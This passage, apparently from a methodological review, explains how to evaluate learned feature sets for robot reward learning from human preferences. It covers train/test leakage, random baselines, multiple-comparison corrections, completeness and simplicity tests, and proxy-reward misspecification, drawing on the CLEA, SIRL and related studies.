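A simulated person has only the preferences its programmer thought to include. If the programmer didn't account for the signed contracts on the desk, the simulated owner won't object to coffee on them, and the test won't penalize a feature set that leaves contracts out.

The choice of simulated world can also change which method performs best. Bobu and colleagues describe an experiment in which features from a variational autoencoder were no better than the raw recordings for a robot arm with seven joints. The features did better in a simple grid world, because the factors that varied there were easier to separate. Testing only in the grid world would have made the features look more useful for the arm than they were.

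Real people's choices reflect whatever they care about, including things no one has thought of, so only their choices can reveal that a feature is missing from everyone's list. But a prediction about a real person may be wrong because the features lack something, because the learner had too few answers, or because the person chose carelessly.

Repeating some questions helps to separate these causes. Suppose a person chooses the option they like less on 10% of questions, at random. They will then give the same answer twice on 82% of repeated questions (1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and even a perfect model of their taste will predict only 90% of their answers. A feature set that reaches 89% for this person can improve by only one percentage point, while one that reaches 89% for someone who never slips could still improve by 11.

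Rankings hide some of this inconsistency. Someone who answers separate questions can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a ranking can't include such a cycle. Scores based on rankings will therefore tend to look better than scores based on separate questions to the same person.

Dennler and colleagues tested predictions against real rankings and used simulated answers to track the learner's performance over 100 questions, which would have taken a real participant about 45 minutes to answer.

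### Which rivals to include

An accuracy of 90% means little until the engineer knows what other feature sets achieve on the same choices. Dennler and colleagues compared seven feature learners:

| Feature learner | What shaped its features |
|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; the network keeps its random starting weights |
| Pretrained | Data that other developers collected for other purposes |
| Autoencoder (AE) | The behaviours alone |
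| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | The behaviours alone |
| CLEA | What people tried and passed over |
| CLEA+AE | Both the behaviours and what people tried |
| CLEA+VAE | Both the behaviours and what people tried |

The random network is the most informative comparison on the list. An untrained network still gives different numbers to different behaviours, and often gives similar numbers to similar recordings, so a reward network trained on these numbers can learn quite a lot. If people simply prefer large head movements to small ones, random features will probably preserve enough of the size of a movement to predict most choices. The random network's score shows how much of the accuracy comes from easy questions and a capable reward network. A fair measure of a feature set is therefore its gain over this score, rather than over the 50% expected from guessing.

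Including a random network mattered in the CLEA study, where it was among the best at predicting choices between head movements. Without it, an engineer might have credited CLEA's high accuracy there to its training. A single random network can do well or badly by chance, so it is best to average over several.

It is also worth comparing learned features with the raw recording, as all three measured comparisons that Bobu and colleagues review do. In one of them, by Tucker and colleagues, learned features were up to 60% better aligned than the raw recording, but in another the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Dennler and colleagues similarly trained a reward network for each person directly on the raw behaviours, and CLEA+AE predicted choices better than these networks for all three kinds of behaviour.

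The methods being compared should also differ in as few respects as possible. CLEA+AE and the plain autoencoder use the same type of network, so a difference in their results is good evidence about the triplet loss. The pretrained models differ from CLEA in design, size and training data, so a difference in results is much harder to explain. The reward learner that uses the features should be the same for every method. Dennler and colleagues used the same reward network throughout, with two layers of 256 units, and trained it for 60 passes through the data.

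Finally, the competing methods need as much tuning as the proposed one. Dennler and colleagues tried the same seven values, from 0.01 to 10, for how strongly the variational autoencoder is pulled towards a bell-shaped distribution. For sounds and for head movements they chose 10, the largest value they tried. A larger value might have worked better, so the study may slightly understate how well this method can perform.

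### Splitting the answers

The learner must not be trained on the answers used to test it. Dennler and colleagues used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. A ranking of five behaviours contains 10 pairs, so ten rankings per person give 100 pairs, with about 30 for testing.

Shuffling the 100 pairs and setting 30 aside for testing leaks answers. Suppose a person ranks five videos A, B, C, D and E from best to worst. If the training set contains "A over B" and "B over C", then "A over C" is no longer a real test, because a reward gives each video a single score. Any reward that fits the two training pairs must also put A above C.

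If each pair has a 70% chance of going into the training set, the chance that a test pair follows from the training pairs in this way depends on how far apart the two behaviours are in the ranking:

| Places apart | Pairs per ranking | Chance that the training pairs imply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 49% |
| 3 | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 1 | 91% |

On average, the training pairs imply 39% of the test answers. A feature set that is unrelated to people's preferences but gives every behaviour different numbers could therefore get those 39% right, plus half of the other 61% by guessing, for an accuracy of about 70%. Its actual accuracy would be higher, because a video that wins most of its training comparisons will probably win the next one too.

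The leak raises every feature set's score, but not equally. It favours sets that make each behaviour easy to memorize, for example because they have many dimensions, over sets that group behaviours by what people care about.

The remedy is to keep each ranking whole and put seven rankings in the training set and three in the test set. This also gives 70 training pairs and 30 test pairs, so readers can't tell from the percentages alone which kind of split a study used. In the CLEA study, much of the random network's success with head movements could be due to leaked answers if the data were split by pairs. If they were split by rankings, that success would suggest that preferences about head movements are simple.

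Splitting the data by ranking still leaks information if the same behaviour appears in several rankings. A network can learn that a person loves one particular behaviour and then predict later rankings that contain it, without learning why the person loves it. To test whether the features capture the reason, the engineer can test only on behaviours that the person has not ranked before. An even stricter test uses behaviours that were set aside before the features were trained. Without that step, the test can show that the features work for new people, but not that they work for new behaviours.

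### Choosing what to show

Another problem is how to pick the behaviours that people rank. Dennler and colleagues picked them using the feature sets under test. This makes sense if each set is also meant to find behaviours that people like, but it makes it harder to compare how well the sets predict preferences.

Suppose we use one feature set to choose five sounds that are far apart in its values. That feature set will separate them easily, while another may give two of them nearly the same values. If we used the other feature set to choose the sounds, the advantage might be reversed. These effects partly cancel out if we use every feature set equally to choose sounds, but three of the seven learners in the CLEA study were variants of CLEA, which presumably separate behaviours in similar ways.

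It is safer to pick the test behaviours without using any of the feature sets, for example at random from the full catalogue. Each feature set can still be used to choose its own training questions, since choosing good questions is part of its purpose. Many randomly picked behaviours will be plainly unsuitable, though. Nearly any feature set is enough to separate good behaviours from absurd ones, so a purely random test may be too easy. An engineer could first have a few people who take no other part in the study remove the absurd options.

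### How much thirty pairs can show

With 30 test pairs, each pair is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the true accuracy for a person is 0.95, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 30) ≈ 0.04

A measured accuracy of 0.95 for one person is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of 0.90 or 0.99. This calculation assumes that the 30 pairs are independent, but they come from only three rankings, and misjudging one video can make as many as four pairs wrong. If all the pairs in a ranking were right or wrong together, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05 / 3), or about 0.13. The actual standard error is between that and the 0.04 for independent pairs.

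Averaging over 42 people reduces a standard error of 0.04 per person to about 0.006. The unit to count is the person, because people differ and the engineer wants to know about the next person. Pooling everyone's pairs and treating them as 1,260 separate observations would therefore be a mistake. The test should use one accuracy per person for each feature set and be based on the differences between feature sets within each person.

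### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of seven feature learners takes 21 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference where there is none. If the 21 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. Repeating them for videos, sounds and head movements gives 63 comparisons and about three false alarms on average.

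The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 21 comparisons, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Dennler and colleagues first tested whether the learners differed at all, using an analysis of variance that allows for each person having a score under every learner, and then compared the learners in pairs with a Bonferroni correction. *Holm's method* protects equally well and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

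The general rule is to count every comparison that could have produced the claim. If the claim is that CLEA beats at least one rival on at least one kind of behaviour, any of the comparisons could have produced it, so they all count. A claim that CLEA beats every rival needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because every one of them has to succeed.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose 42 people each have 30 test pairs, and chance in those pairs is the only source of error. A difference between two feature sets then has to be about 0.025 to have an 80% chance of being detected without correction, and about 0.035 with a correction for 21 comparisons. Smaller differences will often go undetected, so "no significant difference" does not mean that two feature sets are equally good.

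An engineer can keep most of this power by choosing fewer comparisons beforehand. Testing one version of CLEA against the random network, the pretrained model and the two autoencoders takes only four comparisons, so the threshold is 0.0125. The engineer should write down the version, the dimension, the main measure and the statistical test before looking at any test answers.

Picking the best feature set after seeing the results inflates its score, even when nobody runs a statistical test. If seven feature sets are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 0.04, the best of the seven will score about 0.05 too high on average. No single variant of CLEA did best on videos, sounds and head movements, so anyone using the method must pick one and needs fresh data to find out how good it is.

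Comparisons that use simulated people need a different safeguard, because an engineer can run enough simulations to make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Dennler and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they tested giving later trials more weight. Instead of relying on p-values from the simulated answers, they counted how often each version won across 45 combinations of method, kind of behaviour and dimension. The original version won 22 times and the weighted version won 23 times.

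## Testing completeness: can the features express what people prefer?

A feature set is complete if some reward computed from it reproduces the person's preferences. In their 2024 survey, Bobu and colleagues say such a set makes the person's true objective *realizable*. If experimenters know which features matter to someone, they can try to recover those features from the learned ones. Otherwise, they can train a reward on the learned features and count how many of the person's choices not used in training it predicts.

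*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used both tests. In its method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, a person sees three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. The method then trains features on these answers, with the same triplet loss that CLEA later applied to exploratory actions. Dennler and colleagues took their prediction test from *SIRL*.

### Recovering features that are already known

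The recovery test has four steps:

1. Compute the true features of many movements, such as the distance to the laptop, and put them on a common scale.
2. Run the same movements through the trained feature network without changing its weights.
3. On 80% of the movements, fit a linear regression that predicts the true features from the learned ones.
4. Predict the true features of the other 20% and average the squared errors.

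Bobu and colleagues call the result *feature prediction error*. It resembles the first term of the alignment formula, but it is measured on movements that were not used to fit the linear map. Random numbers attached to each situation would therefore fail this test.

The test used two simulated worlds. In the first, a robot crossed a five-by-five grid containing a laptop and two obstacles, and 19 numbers described each path. The second had a robot arm with seven joints and used 2,037 numbers to describe each movement, 97 for each of 21 moments. Simulated people judged the arm by its height above the table, the tilt of its hand, its distance from a laptop and its distance from a person. Every method had to compress a movement into six numbers.

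With enough similarity questions, SIRL's features had a lower error in both worlds than those of a variational autoencoder, an untrained network, and networks trained on simulated people's preferences. For one of the preference-trained networks, the questions were split among 50 simulated people, at most 20 each. In the grid world, that network recovered the true features less well than the untrained network did.

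An average error can hide a missing feature. Suppose four true features each have values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 for a feature gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. A learned set that recovers three features perfectly but contains no information about the fourth therefore has an average error of about 0.021. A set that recovers all four slightly imprecisely can have the same average, so an engineer should check the error for each feature separately.

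The regression is also linear, so the test penalizes sets such as D in the earlier example, as the alignment formula does. These sets contain the right information, but in a form that a linear regression can't fully use.

The larger limitation is that the test needs a list of true features. In their later test with ten real people, Bobu and colleagues told participants that two things mattered, the distances to the table and to the laptop. SIRL's features predicted these distances about twice as well as an untrained network's did. But Bobu and colleagues admit that they had almost "engineered" what the participants cared about. If a participant had also disliked sudden movements, that would not have affected the score.

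### Predicting unseen choices

The second test needs only data on a person's choices. The experimenter fixes the learned features, trains a reward on them using some of the choices, and checks it on the rest. *Test preference accuracy* is the share of the unseen choices that the reward predicts correctly. The reward is usually a neural network, because completeness requires only that some reward on the features captures what the person prefers, however complicated that reward is.

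Bobu and colleagues simulated 20 people with random weights on the four true features and trained each person's reward on 10 to 190 answers. SIRL again beat all the rival methods in both worlds after learning its features from 1,000 similarity questions. With only 100 questions, it lost its advantage on the arm.

The ten real participants each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. Bobu and colleagues assigned the preferences through short scenarios, such as one where there was smoke in the kitchen, so the arm should stay high above the table. SIRL's features predicted the participants' choices better than an untrained network did (p = 0.025). Features trained on nine people's similarity answers did about as well for the tenth person, which suggests that people can share the work of teaching the features. However, the effect was much smaller than in simulation, and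 most of the participants had a technical background.

The predictions were slightly better for the six people whose scenario involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that SIRL had mixed the two together. If it had, someone who cared only about the laptop would be harder to satisfy than the average accuracy suggests.

How much accuracy should a missing feature cost? Suppose the person never slips, the missing feature is unrelated to the others, and the learner gets everything else right. Suppose also that the differences between behaviours, in both the known and the missing part of the reward, follow bell curves. If the missing feature accounts for a share m of the variation in reward, the best possible accuracy is 1 − arcsin(√m)/π:

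| Share of the variation in reward that the features miss | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% |

Leaving out one of four equally important features therefore reduces accuracy to 83%, which a test should detect easily. Even at 97% accuracy, a feature that accounts for 1% of the variation could be missing. A feature's share of the variation also depends on which behaviours people see in the test. If the feature hardly varies among them, its share will be small, however much it would matter to the person elsewhere.

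### CLEA against its rivals

Dennler and colleagues gave the reward network 128 features per behaviour. To learn a reward directly from the raw recordings, they joined an untrained feature network to the reward network and adjusted both using one person's rankings. The mean accuracies were:

| Kind of behaviour | CLEA+AE | Reward learned from raw recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.973 | 0.938 |
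| Sound | 0.940 | 0.902 |
| Head movement | 0.971 | 0.569 |

On 30 test pairs, a score of 0.973 means less than one wrong prediction per person, and 0.569 means about 13. Elsewhere in the paper, Dennler and colleagues give slightly different scores for CLEA+AE (0.974, 0.949 and 0.979) without explaining why, so a difference of a percentage point between methods shouldn't count for much.

The evidence for CLEA is good for videos and sounds. On each, CLEA+AE still beat the random network, the pretrained model and both autoencoders after a Bonferroni correction.

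For head movements, however, Dennler and colleagues report in the main text that CLEA, CLEA+AE and the random network tied for first place and were all significantly better than the remaining methods. In an appendix, they correct for multiple comparisons and find no significant difference between any two methods. The corrected result is the one to rely on, since they compared every pair of methods. It gives no evidence that training on exploratory actions made the features for head movements more complete.

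### Why untrained features can pass

The recording of raw head movements contains at least as much information as any features computed from it, so missing information cannot explain its score of 0.569. In their survey, Bobu and colleagues make the same point about robots. In theory, a robot's observations capture everything the person cares about, as long as the sensors pick it up, but learning a reliable reward directly from them takes a huge amount of varied data.

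The random network had the same design as the feature network in the raw-recording test, and both started with random weights. The only difference was that Dennler and colleagues kept the random network's weights fixed. It tied for first place, while the network whose weights could change during training was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Dennler and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data. Accuracy on test preferences therefore depends on how easily a network can learn from about 70 pairs, as well as on what the features contain.

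If shuffling the pairs had leaked test answers, any reward that fitted its training pairs should have scored about 70%, as calculated earlier. The overfitted network scored only 57%, which suggests that Dennler and colleagues kept each ranking whole. In that case, the random network probably did well because people's preferences about head movements are simple.

Random weights can preserve a lot of information because they mix the numbers in a recording without necessarily destroying them. Suppose a head movement comes down to its size s and its speed v, and an untrained network produces two features:

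φ₁ = 0.8s − 0.3v and φ₂ = −0.2s + 0.9v

Neither feature means anything to a person, but a reward network can easily compute the size of the movement, s, because 0.9φ₁ + 0.3φ₂ = 0.66s. It can compute the speed in a similar way. Information would be lost only if the two features were multiples of each other. Real networks also contain steps that discard information, but 128 random features leave plenty of room for behaviours that vary in only a few ways.

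The reward network is flexible enough to undo such mixing. With 128 inputs and two layers of 256 units, it has about 99,000 adjustable weights. But it doesn't get enough answers to learn a complicated rule. Whether a video shows a map, for example, depends on a combination of thousands of pixels. Random features may preserve those pixels well enough, but 70 answers are too few for the network to learn to recognize maps. This is probably why CLEA beat the random network on videos but not on head movements.

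The word "random" means something different in the SIRL study. In the prediction test, Bobu and colleagues kept SIRL's features fixed but let training adjust the networks of all the competing methods, because those methods performed better that way. Their random baseline is therefore closer to what Dennler and colleagues call learning directly from raw recordings. It often beat the networks that had been trained on other people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks had learned misleading correlations, which made them a worse starting point than a random network.

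Adjusting the rivals gives them an advantage, and it makes sense when the aim is to find the best way to learn a reward. A test of completeness, though, should keep the features fixed. An adjustable network can recover from the recording whatever the original features left out, so it may score well even if those features were incomplete.

The engineer can also check the test itself by giving every behaviour a random score, ranking the behaviours by score, and training a reward as usual. Nothing about the behaviours can predict these scores, so accuracy on a sound test should be close to 50%. If accuracy is clearly higher, the network is memorizing behaviours, and the engineer should fix the split between training and test data before comparing feature sets.

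### Noticing a missing feature during use

A feature set can pass every test in the laboratory and still lack something that matters to a new owner. The 2020 method of Bobu and colleagues, which estimates how well any set of weights w explains a person's input, gives the robot a way to notice this. It expresses the fit as a confidence β, and the same idea carries over to comparisons:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β w·(φ(B) − φ(A))))

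At β = 0 the person appears to answer at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the option with the higher reward. The weights must have a fixed overall size, because doubling them and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. If the most probable β is low for every candidate set of weights, no reward the robot can express explains the person's answers well. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on.

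Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people, who guided a robot arm carrying a cup. When the task was to avoid a laptop, which was among the robot's features, one clean demonstration gave a most probable value of 100 for β, which measures the robot's confidence. Combining all twelve participants' demonstrations reduced it to about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop, though the robot still identified the right feature.

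When the participants instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low and no candidate stood out. This combination is a better sign of a missing feature than low confidence alone, but it disappears when a known feature happens to change along with the missing one, as in the earlier example of the body and the laptop.

Confidence can also be low because a feature is present but has the wrong formula. The robot's table feature added up the hand's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal path under that formula dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the arm gradually because that looked more natural. The robot interpreted one such demonstration as noisy, and it needed all twelve to infer clearly that they were about distance from the table.

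In comparisons, a missing feature can look exactly like carelessness. The mug's owner, for example, has weights of +2 for speed, −4 for tilt and −3 for closeness to the laptop. Suppose that in every pair the tilts are equal and one movement is faster by 0.4. The faster movement is closer to the laptop by 0.6 in half of the pairs and further away by 0.6 in the other half. The owner picks it 27% of the time in the first half and 93% of the time in the second, or 60% overall.

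Another owner might like speed just as much, not care about the laptop, and be only half as decisive. This owner would also pick the faster movement 60% of the time. A robot with features only for speed and tilt would get the same record from both owners, so it couldn't distinguish the one whose preferences require a new feature.

Asking about the same pairs twice can distinguish the two owners. The owner who cares about the laptop has a fairly stable opinion about each pair and gives the same answer twice 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the indecisive owner. About 30 repeated pairs would usually be enough to reveal a difference this large, as long as enough time passes for people to forget their first answers.

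A more direct approach is to ask the owner twice about pairs of movements that have the same feature values. The robot's model predicts that the two answers will agree only half of the time. For the earlier pair that matched on speed and tilt, where the owner picked the safer movement 86% of the time, the two answers agree 76% of the time. The engineer can also ask the owner what makes one of the movements in such a pair better.

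### What a missing feature costs

Missing a feature that seldom matters lowers the score on a prediction test only slightly. The omission can do more harm once a robot optimizes, meaning it looks for the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

Suppose the robot has 10 seconds to spare on each delivery. It can spend x seconds keeping the mug level and y seconds going round the laptop. The value to the owner is √x + √y, so the first seconds spent on either one help most. The robot's features include x but not y, so its reward is √x. At first, it spends 4 seconds on each and leaves 2 unused. It might then improve its reward like this:

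| Seconds on keeping level (x) | Seconds on the laptop (y) | Robot's reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The robot's reward rises at every step. The owner benefits at first, while the robot uses up spare time, but then loses as it takes time away from the laptop. An engineer who checked only the first step would conclude the features were good enough.

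*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem, in which a person values several attributes of the world but the robot's reward, called the proxy, includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher reward, so it would not have finished optimizing.

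In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two the designer picks, total value rises at first and then drops below its starting level.

In the mug example the loss has a limit, because y can't go below zero. The owner ends up with 3.16, compared with 4.47 for the best split of 5 seconds each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the loss has no limit, roughly, if the missing attribute can keep getting worse and there is no way to push any attribute to an extreme while keeping the total value above some fixed level.

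For example, let the owner's value be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), again with x + y at most 10, but allow y to be negative. The value is about −0.01 at (5, 5), −7.4 at (12, −2) and −148 at (15, −5). Over the same range, the robot's reward, −e^(−x), improves by less than 0.01. Further gains in x soon add almost nothing to the owner's value, but the robot keeps pursuing them, and the loss from lowering y grows rapidly.

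These results depend on competition between the attributes. If going round the laptop also made the mug steadier, a robot that optimized steadiness would protect the laptop without having a feature for it. The results also depend on the robot optimizing as far as it can, and the owner in the table would have been better off if it had stopped early. Many robots also face physical limits, as in the mug example, where the mug can't get closer to the laptop than touching it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, at least in theory, the person can gain if they can change the proxy at regular intervals, which requires someone to notice what it is missing.

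### Judging the behaviour as well as the predictions

High accuracy on test pairs doesn't guarantee that a robot will choose good behaviour. Suppose a catalogue contains 5,000 movements, and the reward ranks them all correctly except for 50 that pass over the laptop, which it puts at the top. A random pair includes at least one of those 50 about 2% of the time, so accuracy is at least 98%, and there is a 55% chance that a person's 30 test pairs will include none of them. But a robot that picks the movement with the highest reward will pick one of those 50 every time.

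These errors matter more when the robot has more options. A robot that plays videos from a fixed catalogue can only go wrong by choosing the wrong video, while one that plans its own arm movements searches through far more possibilities, including many unlike anything in the test pairs.

A stricter test is therefore to have the robot optimize its learned reward and then evaluate the resulting behaviour. With a catalogue of behaviours, the robot picks the one with the highest learned reward. A robot that has to react to its surroundings is instead trained to follow a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in each situation, and then observed as it acts.

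Bobu and colleagues' study of physical corrections did this on a real robot arm. The arm replanned its path after every push. The errors reported earlier are the differences between the features of the path it took and those of the movement participants were asked to teach it.

Participants also rated the robot. They noticed that the version that estimated its own confidence made fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.005), but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that detects a missing feature can avoid learning the wrong thing, but it still can't do what the person asked.

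Neither the SIRL study nor the CLEA study had people judge the behaviours that scored highest under the learned rewards. Adding this to the CLEA study would have taken little extra time. In the fifth and tenth rankings, participants ranked the winners of earlier rounds, so Dennler and colleagues knew each person's favourite by the end. In an eleventh round, participants could have ranked that favourite against the highest-scoring behaviour from each of several feature sets, without knowing which was which. A difference between two feature sets would be statistically significant if at least 28 of the 42 participants ranked the same set's behaviour higher.

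A poor result in such a test might mean that the features lack something, that the reward network had too few answers, or that the planner failed to find the best movement. A simulated person with known preferences can help separate these causes. The engineer first gives the planner the true reward. If the movement is still poor, the problem is in the planner. If the movement is good, the engineer trains a reward on the learned features with thousands of varied simulated answers. If the robot now behaves well, the reward network had too few answers before. If the robot still carries the mug over the laptop, the features are probably incomplete.

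## Testing simplicity: is a weighted sum enough, and how many questions does it take?

The neural reward in the completeness test had about 99,000 adjustable weights, while a linear reward on the same 128 features has 128. If the linear reward is good enough, far fewer weights have to be learned from each new user. Dennler and colleagues add that linear rewards are easier to store, interpret and compare. A low score in their simplicity test can mean either that no good weights exist or that finding them takes too many questions.

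### Estimating the weights

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely candidates for a person's weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The person chooses a behaviour with features (1, 0) over one with features (0, 1). Under the first candidate, the chosen behaviour has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, so the Bradley-Terry model gives this choice a probability of 73%. Under the second candidate, the rewards are reversed and the probability is 27%.

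*Bayes' rule* multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the probability it gave to the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of (1, 0) becomes

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second choice of the same kind raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If the person makes the opposite choice the third time, it falls back to 73%.

Real weights can take any value, so Dennler and colleagues start by treating every list of weights in the unit ball (every list whose length as a vector is at most 1) as equally likely. After each answer, they represent the updated probabilities with a sample of weight lists that has more lists where the probability is higher.

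Stanford's slides measure how much an answer reveals about a single feature's weight as p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two behaviours on that feature, where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The first factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so an answer the learner could already predict adds little. The squared difference matters even more. If the answers are equally hard to predict, it takes a hundred questions about behaviours that differ by 0.1 to learn as much as from one question about behaviours that differ by 1.

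The scale of the features therefore matters when the weights have to stay in the unit ball. If two behaviours are 0.1 apart, even the strongest preference the ball allows predicts the person's choice only 52.5% of the time. Multiplying every feature by 30 raises this to 95%, though the features contain the same information. An engineer should put all the feature sets on a common scale before comparing how fast the learner finds the weights.

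### The alignment score

To follow the learner's progress, Dennler and colleagues use an *alignment score*, which has little in common with Bobu and colleagues' alignment formula apart from the name. It is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and a reference list of weights, averaged over the M lists in the learner's current sample:

alignment = (1/M) Σ (w_ref · w_est) / (‖w_ref‖ ‖w_est‖)

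The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so it doesn't measure how decisive the person is. In the example with two candidates, if the reference is (1, 0), the score starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.73 and then 0.88. With the unit ball, it starts at about 0 because every direction is as likely as its opposite.

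Dennler and colleagues plot the score against the number of answers and report the area under the curve over 100 comparisons. Dividing that area by 100 gives the average score. Suppose the score climbs steadily from 0 to 0.8 over the first 10 questions with one feature set, and over the first 90 with another. Their averages are 0.76 and 0.44, so faster improvement gives a higher result. But a set that climbs steadily to 0.46 in 10 questions and then stops improving also averages 0.44. Someone who can answer 100 questions would much prefer the slow set that reaches 0.8, while someone willing to answer only 15 would prefer the one that stops at 0.46, so the engineer needs to see the curve as well as its area.

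### CLEA's results

Dennler and colleagues computed the area for five dimensions and three kinds of behaviour, which gives 15 combinations. A set trained with CLEA came first in 13 of them, and CLEA+VAE alone came first in 10. Three of the seven feature learners were variants of CLEA, so if all seven were equally good, we would expect a variant to win about six times and CLEA+VAE about twice. These are the scores averaged over the five dimensions:

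| Feature learner | Video | Sound | Head movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Autoencoder (AE) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| CLEA | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| CLEA+AE | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| CLEA+VAE | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The count of wins is impressive, but the scores are low and seem unstable. The highest in any combination is 0.438. In an appendix, Dennler and colleagues give a second set of scores for what should be the same CLEA models, and CLEA+AE scores 0.440 on videos with eight features, compared with 0.315 in the original results. That difference is larger than its original lead over the variational autoencoder in that combination, which was 0.046. In another appendix, they report that CLEA+AE was significantly better than every other set on videos when averaged over dimensions,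 although it is level with CLEA+VAE in the published scores.

### The favourite as a stand-in for the weights

The larger difficulty is the reference. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so Dennler and colleagues used the features of the person's favourite behaviour in their place. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a person's true weights are (0, 1), and the choice is between behaviours with features (10, 1) and (0, 0.9). Their rewards are 1 and 0.9, so the favourite is (10, 1). If the learner estimates the weights perfectly, its score is

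(0 × 10 + 1 × 1) / (1 × √101) ≈ 0.10

A learner that concludes the person cares only about the first feature, which is exactly wrong, scores 0.995.

The favourite happened to have a large value on a feature the person doesn't care about. Adding 5 to the second feature of every behaviour wouldn't change any choice, because choices depend only on the differences between behaviours, but it would turn the favourite into (10, 6) and raise the perfect estimate's score to 0.51. Centring both features on zero and giving them the same spread is a more principled fix. The favourite then becomes (1, 1) and the perfect estimate scores 0.71, but so does the exactly wrong estimate.

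The method works if all the behaviours' feature vectors have the same length and the catalogue contains a behaviour in every direction, because the behaviour with the highest reward then points the same way as the weights. Real catalogues are sparser. Suppose that eight features follow independent bell curves with the same spread, the person's reward is exactly linear, and the favourite is the best of 40 behaviours, roughly the number each participant ranked. A perfect estimate then scores about 0.65 on average, and less with more features.

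The bell-shaped features of a variational autoencoder come closer to this favourable case, which may account for part of CLEA+VAE's success. The plain variational autoencoder also scored higher than the plain autoencoder on all three kinds of behaviour. Comparing CLEA+VAE with the plain variational autoencoder is therefore the fairest test of what exploratory actions add, because both have bell-shaped features. On average, CLEA+VAE scored 0.05 higher on videos and 0.14 higher on sounds, and there was no difference on head movements.

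The paper describes the source of the 100 answers in two ways. According to the main text, they come from splitting each participant's rankings into pairs, which fits, since ten rankings of five behaviours give 100 pairs. An appendix calls them simulated comparisons. If a program generated the answers from the reference weights, the simulated person has, by construction, a reward that is linear in whichever feature set is being tested. The score could still show how quickly the learner finds the weights, but not that a weighted sum suits the real participants.

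### Different weights, same choices

Even when the reference is someone's true weights, alignment with it can be misleading, because very different weights can lead to the same choices. If a robot's feature set includes the tilt of the mug twice, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two copies give every behaviour the same reward, yet their alignment is 0.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that distances between weights correlate poorly with differences in what the rewards do. In one of their experiments, they described Reddit comments by 11 numbers, five of which were readability formulas, such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level and the Coleman–Liau index. Moving weight from one readability formula to another probably changes few rankings, but it can greatly change the cosine between the old and new weights.

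They compare rewards by their effects instead, in three ways:

- Log-likelihood uses a fixed set of questions and measures how probable one reward makes the answers that the other would give.
- The ρ-projection turns the rewards of a fixed list of behaviours into shares that add up to 1, using e^R for each behaviour, and measures the distance between the two lists of shares. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do rewards of 5, 6 and 7.
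- EPIC, a distance from earlier work, ignores differences between rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.

Log-likelihood is the easiest to use with real people, because their answers can replace those of the second reward. It also contains more information than accuracy. Two rewards may both predict 27 of 30 choices correctly, but their log-likelihoods will differ if one gave each of those 27 choices a probability of 55% and the other gave each 95%.

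Ellis and colleagues also used these measures to choose the questions. Choosing by information gain aims to reduce uncertainty about all the weights, including those that hardly affect the behaviours the system will meet later. In one experiment, the learner asked simulated people about comments on a veterinary forum and then judged comments on a philosophy forum. Choosing questions by log-likelihood or by the ρ-projection produced better rewards than choosing them by information gain. The number of questions a feature set seems to need therefore depends on how the learner picks them, so comparisons of feature sets should use the same rule for choosing questions.

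### Linear against neural rewards

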